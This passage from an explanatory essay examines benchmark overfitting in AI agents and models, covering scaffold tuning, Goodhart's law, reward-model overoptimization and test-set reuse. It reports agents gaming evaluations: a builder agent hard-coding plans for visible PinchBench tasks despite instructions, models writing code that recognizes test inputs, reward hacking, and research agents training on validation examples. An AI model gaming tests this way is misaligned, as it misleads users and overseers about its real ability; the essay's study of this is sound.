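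Five other tasks give a cleaner comparison because the builder improves a working agent on an existing benchmark, and the visible and held-out cases come from the same pool. Over 25 runs, the tuned agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. In nine runs, they improved on the visible cases but got worse on the held-out ones. Wang, Qian and colleagues found agents fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the runs. On PinchBench, a test of office work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agent used keywords to match each request to a ready-made plan for one of the visible kinds of task. It gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones.

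Some of the 13.1 points are luck. The researchers kept the version with the best visible score, and in 19 runs that version solved at most one more case than the runner-up. Single results are also very noisy, as the same starting agent scored anywhere from 21 to 68 when the researchers measured it five times on the held-out PinchBench cases. The average over 25 runs is more reliable, but much of the held-out gain comes from BrowseComp, which tests finding facts on the web. On the other four benchmarks, the tuned agents did worse than the starting agent on 109 held-out cases and better on 79.

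The BrowseComp gains show that tuning on visible cases can raise scores on held-out ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first version scored zero because it had dropped the authorization code from its requests. The builder restored the code, improved how the agent read responses, and revised its research instructions. The held-out score rose from the starting agent's 18% to 46%. As on Terminal-Bench, general repairs carried over to held-out cases, unlike recipes for particular tasks.

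Builders also did worse when they had no visible cases to work toward. In a smaller experiment on two tasks, with three runs per condition, giving them two visible cases raised the average held-out score from 0 to 34 for translation and from 4 to 34 for making slides. Adding two more cases brought no further improvement.

### Training on the test itself

Changing a model's weights might have different effects from changing its scaffold. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, looked at this by deliberately cheating. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's practice questions and another on the test questions, then gave both copies the test. If $P_{\text{train}}$ is the first copy's score and $P_{\text{test}}$ the second's, the Oracle Performance Gap is

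$$\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}.$$

A large gap means that seeing the test in advance helped a lot. With reinforcement learning, it hardly helped at all. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and a medical exam:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on practice questions | Trained on test questions |
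|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (medical) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are no longer a useful test of generalization, because their practice and test questions are so similar. The same results are encouraging for developers who train on benchmark-like tasks, because the model improved on questions it had never seen by as much as if it had practiced on them.

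Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, left a gap of 5% to 36%. This suggests that it encourages memorizing more than reinforcement learning does, but the comparison is shaky. On MATH, the model scored 68.8% before any training and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test questions, so the fine-tuning may have gone badly. The worked solutions also came from another model, whereas labs often fine-tune on attempts that passed in their own environments.

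The gains shrank as the problems became less familiar. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested it on five groups of 80 problems, each further in meaning from the training set. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the nearest group, then 6.5, 5 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. A smaller model showed the same decline. The 2.5-point loss is only two problems in 80, so it is weak evidence that training did harm, but the steady decline in both models is more convincing. Models trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones.

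### Precise instructions

IFEval, a popular chat test, checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences. It has only 25 kinds of instruction, which makes it easy to train for. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new kinds. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval. But some of the drop must come from difficulty, because the new instructions were designed to be challenging. One, for example, asks for exactly two statements for every question.

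Their training experiments are more informative. They used reinforcement learning to train a version of Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on IFEval's instructions and 29 new kinds that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Much of the skill therefore carried over to instructions it had never practiced. When they varied how many of IFEval's instructions they trained on, using all of them gave the best IFEval score but made much less difference on IFBench. Benchmark tuning would look roughly like this to an outsider, with a higher score on the published test and little change on a similar one.

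Training on varied tasks seems to help, although gains from even narrow training can carry over to other tasks. In *VerIF* (2025), a model trained on only five types of instruction improved on most types in IFEval, including some it hadn't been trained on.

The training that improved Tülu's score on IFBench lowered its score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A model with this training tends to obey the rule even when that makes the recipe worse. The gains carried over to new rules, but many users would probably have preferred the older model.

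### From small tuning loops to frontier labs

The scaffold experiments are fairly close to what developers do, since developers also revise their scaffolds against Terminal-Bench and use models as capable as GPT-5.5. But the experiments had only two to 50 visible cases to tune on. A prompt has room for a separate lesson on each of 12 tasks, but not on each of DeepSeek's 24,667. A human engineer would probably also have noticed a script that recognizes its two test cases by their wording. Telling an automated builder not to hard-code the visible cases may not be enough, because the PinchBench instructions explicitly ruled that out. The AgentSWE results become more relevant as labs hand more of this work to AI agents.

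The weight-training experiments use many more examples but much smaller models, and they test single answers instead of long tasks with tools. Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to writing code. If they do, a lab that trains on thousands of repairs from other Python projects should expect real gains on SWE-bench and on similar private code, and smaller gains on work that looks different. Labs train on many kinds of work at once, which leaves fewer tasks far from anything the model has practiced, but they also train for much longer and have a stronger incentive to raise the published score. These experiments could therefore understate the problem as easily as overstate it.

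A direct test would be to train two copies of a frontier model, one with environments that resemble a particular benchmark and the other with the same amount of different practice in their place, and then compare both copies on users' own tasks. Only labs have the models and the money to run this test.

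## Why does selecting on a score weaken what it tells you?

A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several versions usually gets a better agent with a score that overstates how good it is. The standard name for this problem is Goodhart's law, best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart and a colleague examined whether changes in the money supply came before changes in output and prices, and at first they found quite a stable relationship, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). It broke down once governments relied on it to steer the economy. Goodhart concluded in 1975 that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control purposes. The popular wording of this idea comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is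 about the auditing of British universities. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everyone is expected to get one.

Depending on the mechanism, the thing people care about may get worse or just improve more slowly than the measure, and neither wording distinguishes these outcomes.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting on a score can weaken what it tells you. In the mildest, called regressional, selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as when a developer keeps the best-scoring checkpoint.

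Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that was improving a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. One of its targets was coherence, roughly how well the members of a group belong together. The agent found that it could always raise coherence by making more and smaller groups, and ended up with deep levels full of useless single-item groups. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even so, none of 15 runs met all three of their criteria, and they concluded that the criteria conflicted.

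In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal rise together because they share a cause, and someone then raises the score without changing that cause. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in test-taking, which makes their scores on one test a worse predictor of how they will do on another. With coding agents, skill at debugging raises both the SWE-bench score and performance on a company's private code. A developer who adds notes about Django's test files to the prompt might raise the score without making the agent better at debugging.

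Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that has different aims and knows which measure is used for selection. If buyers choose models by their Chatbot Arena rating, a company can enter a version customized for Arena's voters, as Meta did. The second party can also be the AI agent, as when a model rewarded for passing tests writes code that recognizes the test input. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique, argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be useful. That seems right for benchmarks, because disclosure rules might restrain a company but wouldn't stop a model from exploiting a faulty grader.

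### The simplest case, worked out

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let $A$ be a checkpoint's true ability, meaning the share of tasks it would solve from an endless supply of similar ones. Let $E$ be the error in its test result, which depends on chance in both the choice of tasks and the runs themselves. Its score is then $S=A+E$. Suppose $A$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve), and $E$ averages zero.

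Because $A$ and $E$ are independent, the covariance of ability and score is just $\mathrm{Var}(A)$, while the variance of the score is $\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(E)$. For normal variables, the best estimate of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. If the checkpoints average $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid S=s]-\mu=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,(s-\mu).$$

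The left side is the expected real gain, and $s-\mu$ is the gain in score. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its score alone can therefore expect this fraction of the winner's lead to be real.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that average 70%. Their true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the error in their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The variances are 4 and 2.25, so the scores have a variance of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 4.7 points. Ability accounts for 4/6.25, or 64%, of the variance in scores, so on average about 3.0 of those points are real and 1.7 are luck. If the developer publishes the highest score, it is on average 74.7%, for an agent whose true ability is 73.0%.

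The result changes if the developer tries more checkpoints or uses a noisier test:

| Checkpoints tried | Standard deviation of error | Gain in score | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 points | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 6.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4 points | 8.4 | 1.7 | 6.7 |

On a test as small as DeepSWE, chance produces an error of about 4 points, so four-fifths of the winner's lead would be luck. These figures assume independent checkpoints, but checkpoints from a single training run resemble one another, so the real and apparent gains would probably both be smaller.

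In every row, the developer still gets a better agent than one picked at random. Keeping the top scorer is the best choice available, because discounting every checkpoint's lead by the same fraction doesn't change their order. So an inflated score alone isn't evidence that selection did any harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" In this example, that means multiplying the winner's lead by 0.64. The discount corrects the published number, but the choice of checkpoint still depends partly on luck. With an error-free test, the developer would have found a checkpoint 3.7 points better than average instead of 3.0.

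*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites Goodhart's law as one of several reasons to reject rising benchmark scores as evidence of general capability. Ordinary selection can't support that conclusion, because it exaggerates the score but leaves it informative. The argument would need one of the stronger mechanisms, or evidence of contamination or faulty tests, which the book also discusses.

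The reassuring result depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy selection depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Suppose one of the 20 checkpoints has found a loophole in the grader that adds 20 points to its score and nothing to its ability. That checkpoint will almost certainly score highest, so selecting on the score will be no better than picking at random, and it will be worse if learning the loophole also made the agent less able to do the tasks honestly.

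### When effort is limited

Besides selecting among finished versions, developers decide what their engineers and computers should work on. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the equivalent problem for employers. (The "agent" in the title is the worker, not an AI agent.) Their leading example is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests don't measure.

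In the model, a worker puts effort $t_1$ into measured work and $t_2$ into unmeasured work, at a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The employer pays only for measured results. The worker still does some unmeasured work, because people enjoy working up to a point, but stops when a little more would become a burden. At that point, the marginal cost of unmeasured work is zero. If higher pay then draws more effort into measured work, the model's conditions imply that unmeasured work changes at the rate

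$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1}=-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $C_{22}$, which is positive, is how quickly unmeasured work gets more burdensome as the worker does more of it. $C_{12}$ is how much an extra hour of measured work adds to the burden of the next hour of unmeasured work. If the two kinds of work compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive, and unmeasured work declines as measured work increases. If $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, ten more hours of measured work displace five hours of unmeasured work.

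If the measured work makes the other work easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and both increase. This can happen when the two kinds of work share a skill, such as tracing faults in unfamiliar code. Pyatkin and colleagues' training of Tülu 3 both helped and hurt other work, improving how the model handled new kinds of instruction but lowering the general quality of its answers.

In the model, if we ignore measurement noise, the best rate of pay for measured work is the value of an hour of it minus the value of the unmeasured work that hour displaces. Suppose measured work is worth $100 an hour, unmeasured work is worth $120 an hour, and each hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work. The employer should then pay $40 per hour of measured work. When unmeasured work is essential and every hour spent on one task is taken from the other, the best policy is a fixed wage with no bonus.

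Workers can also raise the measure without doing the work. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes cheating in Atlanta schools after they came under pressure to raise test results. Investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting students' answers.

AI developers differ from the workers in this model in two ways that should soften the effect. Their budgets have been growing, so a quality that no benchmark measures could get a smaller share of the effort and still improve. Buyers also notice some unmeasured qualities in use, and can cancel a subscription if the agent's code is unreadable. The model gives good reason to expect unmeasured qualities to lag where they compete with benchmark work, but it can't predict by how much.

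### Curves that rise and then fall

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then grade a chatbot during training. Because human judgments are expensive, they had a large "gold" reward model choose between the answers instead, and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimized a chatbot's answers to score well on a proxy and checked how the gold model rated them.

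The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes best. If $d$ is a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then held up to $n=60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterward.

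They also proved the selection formula derived above, and pointed out that if normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. It did fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the chatbot drifts toward answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward longer answers will keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem.

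Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, although another simple curve fitted about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much real improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that it grows roughly as

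$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is how far the chatbot may move from its starting point, equal to $d^2$ in the earlier notation. Past a certain point, more optimization brings no further real gain unless there is more data, and data helps slowly. By this rule, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. In their experiments, the formula fitted the best results well, but a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxy. They compare the whole process to picking the best of many draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, which is close to the checkpoint example.

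The experiments establish that a score can keep rising while quality falls, and that luck alone doesn't explain it. But we can't use these curves to predict how a benchmark will behave, because a reward model is a neural network that guesses how much people would like an answer, while a coding benchmark runs the code. Gao and colleagues also left out adversarial Goodhart because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to manipulate their graders. That is no longer a safe assumption, since reward hacking was the most common complaint in Barber and Denain's interviews about RL environments.

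### What each possibility predicts

Testing on fresh tasks of the same kind should distinguish mild inflation from real divergence. If the only problem is luck, the winning checkpoint in the example should fall from 74.7% to about 73% but still beat the average checkpoint's 70%. If the selection favored something useless or harmful outside the test, the winner should lose its lead. GEPA's prompt lost its lead in the terminal experiment by Wang and colleagues, though the experiment included very few attempts.

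Making the test longer should also help separate inflation caused by random error from inflation caused by loopholes. More tasks and runs reduce random error and the inflation it causes, but they won't correct the score of an agent that exploits a loophole shared by all the tasks.

If luck is the only cause, the gap between score and true ability stays the same size over several releases. Suppose the developer starts the next round from the agent with a true ability of 73.0% and again keeps the best-scoring of 20 versions. The new agent will score about 77.7% and have a true ability of about 76.0%, so the gap is again 1.7 points. This assumes that the error is new each time. If later versions inherit quirks that suit the same test tasks, the gap can grow, at a rate that depends on how the developer reuses the test. If what the test rewards really diverges from what users need, the gap widens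 as scores rise, and under the strong form of Goodhart's law, users' results also get worse.

Under the effort model, qualities that no grader checks, such as readable code or a sensible response to a vague request, should lag furthest behind scores at the developers who tune hardest. If these qualities improve about as fast as scores do, both probably depend on the same skills, and tuning has done little harm. A widening gap alone wouldn't show that tuning was to blame, because users may also be giving their agents harder work each year.

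## Does using the same test set again and again wear it out?

The example with 20 checkpoints assumed that chance affected each round of testing independently. But developers test successive versions of an agent on the same tasks and use each score to decide what to try next. In theory, this can make a score almost meaningless. Researchers who looked for this effect on older machine learning benchmarks found very little of it, but agent benchmarks differ in ways that make the finding less reassuring.

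### Systems fixed in advance

Suppose a benchmark's $n$ tasks are a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones, and a system's true ability is the share of that supply it would solve. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one system's score misses its true ability by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. If a developer tests $k$ systems, the chance of at least one such miss is no more than $k$ times that. Setting the total equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

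$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $k$ scores are then within $\varepsilon$ of their true values. On 500 tasks with $\delta=0.05$, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 6 points for one system, about 10 points for 1,000 systems and 13 points for a million. The margin grows this slowly because it depends on $k$ only through a logarithm.

This works only if the developer chose all the systems before seeing any scores. If an engineer reads a score, rewrites the prompt and tests again, the new agent depends partly on those 500 tasks, so the inequality no longer applies to it.

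### A high score from random guesses

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data and picks the winners using the rest. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb the public ranking without learning anything about the problem. The contestant submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions and keeps the sets that score above 50%. The final submission answers each question by a majority vote of those sets.

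On 500 questions, a random set of answers gets half right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The sets that score above 50% average about 51.8%, and a majority vote among them adds up these small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the contestant has about 500 such sets, and their vote should be right on about 79% of the test questions but only half of any new ones.

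The 10-point guarantee still holds for the 1,000 random submissions, because the contestant didn't use any scores to choose them. It fails for the next submission, which the contestant built from those scores. That submission's test score is 29 points higher than its true accuracy. In general, the inflation from this attack grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ until the score nears its ceiling, while the error for systems fixed in advance grows only with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. Hardt and Recht point out in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that the usual guarantee is useless by the time $k$ reaches $n$.

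Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 questions for the public ranking and 8,000 held in reserve. The public score climbed while accuracy on the reserve stayed near 50%. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this does not stop the attack, which works even if each reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 points in this simulation.

Serious developers make deliberate changes rather than random guesses, but luck raises their scores in a similar way, on a small scale. When an engineer tries twenty prompt edits and combines the nine that each seemed to help a little, the resulting gain includes luck along with any real improvements.

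### Counting what the scores reveal

The number of tests matters less than how much the developer learns from them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use a counting argument to make this precise. If everything a developer has learned from the test fits into $b$ bits, those bits can lead to at most $2^b$ different agents. We can treat these as $2^b$ systems fixed in advance, which gives

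$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A single score on 500 tasks has 501 possible values, or about 9 bits, which makes $\varepsilon$ 10 points. A list of which tasks the agent passed and failed can carry 500 bits, which raises $\varepsilon$ to 59 points, too large to be useful. These are worst cases, but they explain why researchers who wanted to reuse a test safely looked for ways to reveal less.

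Dwork and colleagues call their own method the reusable holdout. The analyst works freely with the training data but can consult the test data only through a program. When the analyst proposes a model, the program compares its average result on the two sets. If the results are close, the program only confirms this, which reveals one bit of information. If they differ noticeably, the model has overfitted the training data, and the program releases the test result with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on any one test item. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

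Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public rankings. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Because a score can't improve by that margin many times, most submissions reveal almost nothing. The random-guess attack, which relies on seeing many small differences, achieved little against the Ladder in simulations.

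The Ladder's guarantee is weak on small tests because its worst-case error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test items, $n$. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that limiting the error to one point requires about a million items. On 500 tasks, the same formula gives an error of 13 points, even without its constants and logarithms. Contestants can also get around the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission. Hardt later found an improved attack on it, and reported in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) that adding noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ mostly defeats the attack. On 500 tasks, that standard deviation is 13 points, which is more than the gap between most rival agents, though it would be small on a large test.

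### What happened to ImageNet and Kaggle

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) called unreliable leaderboards "a widely observed phenomenon" in machine learning competitions. In 2019, two large studies found much less damage from reusing test sets than this suggests.

For years, researchers tested models on the same images from two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and published thousands of papers with the results. In CIFAR-10, models sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both by closely following the original procedures, then ran existing models on them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, and attributes most of the fall to distribution shift.

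The best evidence for that explanation is that the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) describe in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If adaptive overfitting had caused the fall, the newer models should have lost much of their lead on the new images, because their designers could build on years of published scores and so had more opportunity to adapt to the old ones. Mania, Miller and colleagues also mention a new test set for MNIST, a still older benchmark of handwritten digits, on which Yadav and Bottou saw no overfitting.

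Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because the public and private parts of its test data come from the same pool. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared rankings on the two parts in over 100 competitions. Contestants had checked their progress against the public part repeatedly, while Kaggle had used the private part only once, yet the meta-analysis found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

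Blum and Hardt had earlier studied one contest, on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be chance. But the order at the top meant little, because only two of the nine submissions ranked just below the public leader differed from it by more than chance could explain.

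### Why reuse did so little damage

One explanation is that competing models are very similar. Mania and colleagues observe that models tend to agree on most test items, so testing a thousand of them is a bit like testing far fewer models that differ more. Similarity also makes comparisons more precise. If two agents have different outcomes on a share $d$ of $n$ tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ due to chance. Two unrelated agents that each solve 80% of 500 tasks would disagree on 32% of them, so the standard deviation would be 2.5 percentage points. If they disagreed on only 10%, it would be 1.4 points.

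Feldman, Frostig and Hardt also show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that an attacker gains less when each question has many possible answers instead of two. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a random guess is right one time in a thousand, so the attacker learns very little from it. Programming tasks are even safer from blind guessing, because a random patch almost never passes the tests. But having many possible answers protects a benchmark only while the right ones are secret.

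Researchers may also use scores more cautiously than the worst case assumes. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer a related explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, which is that successful methods have short descriptions. Thousands of experiments may end in a recipe such as "this architecture, that optimizer, larger batches". By the counting argument, a short recipe can't contain much information about particular test items.

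Bertran and colleagues tested this on AI agents that do machine learning research. Versions of Claude Opus tried to improve models on eight datasets. They ran up to several hundred experiments on each dataset, and after each experiment they saw only a score on the validation data. Scores on fresh data closely tracked the scores the agents saw. The researchers then had another model compress each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a new agent that had never seen the validation data or its scores. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. In another experiment, agents that saw only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw exact scores.

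The result changed when the researchers let the agents see the validation examples and told them to maximize the score no matter what. Some agents then trained on those examples. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 scored more than 10% better on the validation examples than on fresh data, and this advantage disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce the result from a short prompt. The experiment was a deliberate stress test, and some tasks had extra features that rewarded memorizing. Still, it suggests that older benchmarks held up partly because of what researchers could see and how they behaved.

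*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied an automated loop that reused one test set for 200 rounds. In each round, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts types of forest cover, and the loop kept the best change if it raised the score on 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, nearly 20% of the changes it kept brought no real improvement. But the final program was 7.0 points better than the original on fresh data, and the reused test set overstated that gain by only 0.4 points. With 10,000 test examples, it overstated the gain by 0.15 points.

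So a loop can accept many useless changes and still make real progress, while its score stays almost accurate. In this experiment, the score was off by less than half a point after up to 1,600 tests on 2,000 examples, while the random-guess attack could have raised it by about 19 points with the same number of tests. The language model also had 20,000 separate examples for feedback, so it probably relied less on the reused ones.

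### Five hundred public tasks

Agent benchmarks are much smaller than the tests in these studies. If an agent tries each of $n$ tasks once and solves a share $p$, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. The last column of this table applies the earlier formula to 1,000 systems fixed in advance, with $\delta=0.05$.

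| Test | Items | Standard error at 80% | Bound for 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 4.2 points | 24 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.8 points | 10 points |
| Kaggle photo contest, public part | 3,600 | 0.7 points | 4 points |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.2 points | 1 point |

The formulas also assume that the tasks are independent, but nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django. An agent that suits Django gains on many tasks at once, so the score probably predicts performance on other projects even less precisely than the table indicates.

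If Sun and colleagues' result carries over to agents, and inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, as it approximately did between their two test sizes, then the measured gain from their loop would be very roughly 0.9 points too high on 500 tasks and 2 points too high on 89. Inflation of that size couldn't explain GPT-6 Astra's 55-point improvement on ARC-AGI-3, but it could easily decide which of two close rivals ranks first. It would also be larger than the one or two tasks by which Meta-Harness's automatically written scaffold beat the best hand-written one on Terminal-Bench.

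Safer procedures also need more tasks. Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, which reports to the search only whether it accepted a change and requires stronger evidence in later rounds. In their experiments, it accepted no useless changes and ended with almost the same real gain. But if two versions of an agent differ on 10% of 500 tasks, their formula implies that REUSE could reliably detect only improvements of about 5 points or more in a first round with eight candidates, and only larger ones after that.

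A bigger difference is that developers can see much more than Kaggle contestants, who don't know the right answers and get one number per submission. A developer working on SWE-bench can read every task, find the maintainers' fix on GitHub, see which tasks an agent failed, and study a transcript of each attempt. This access is closer to Bertran and colleagues' stress test than to their ordinary experiments, although a developer doesn't have to exploit it as their agents did. Developers also need it for legitimate debugging, which can lead to general improvements in the agent as well as to hints that help with only one task.

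Information about the tasks also spreads between companies. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that researchers borrow ideas from published work, which presumably reports only the best of many models tried on the test set. A company that builds on such work, or copies a rival's published scaffold, can therefore inherit choices tuned to a benchmark it has never run.

Kaggle's private data also let researchers measure overfitting afterward. Many agent benchmarks publish all their tasks, so there is no score on unused tasks to compare with the public score. Private test sets would help, but they would make the benchmarks somewhat less open.

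### Rankings after everyone trains for the test

The older studies measured whether a score predicts performance on new tasks of the same kind, which is a narrower question than whether it predicts usefulness. If training on similar bug repairs raised an agent's score equally on SWE-bench and on new tasks of the same kind, there would be no adaptive overfitting, even if the agent's users saw no benefit.

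Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote much of the research on test reuse, now thinks this kind of training threatens the rankings as well. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that they worked for years, even though researchers broke the statistical rules, because model rankings held up from one dataset to another, although accuracies didn't. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

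Those comparisons gave every design the same training data. Companies now choose their own and seldom disclose it, so a ranking may partly reflect which models had more practice, as Hardt also argued with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner. Hardt proposes giving all the models the same extra practice before testing them. He also warns that rankings that combine many different tests are fragile, because adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of AI benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

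Hardt's point about unequal practice seems right for agents, and it limits what a buyer can infer from the ImageNet result. If training for the test raised every company's score by the same amount, buyers could still use the ranking to choose an agent, but they couldn't use its score to estimate how much work it would do. The ranking could also mislead buyers if some companies trained harder for the test than others.

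The experiments with research agents have measured overfitting when an AI system tunes a machine learning model on thousands of examples, and AgentSWE measured it when builders tuned agents on a few visible cases. Neither shows how much of a company's lead on a public leaderboard comes from repeated use of the same tasks. The closest equivalent to the ImageNet study would be to collect new tasks by SWE-bench Verified's original rules, then run older and newer agents on both sets with the same scaffolds. If the newer agents kept their lead on the new tasks, reuse would have done little harm. A smaller lead would be harder to interpret, because the newer models may also have seen the old tasks' answers during training.

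## When scores fall on new tasks, how can tuning be told from memorised answers?

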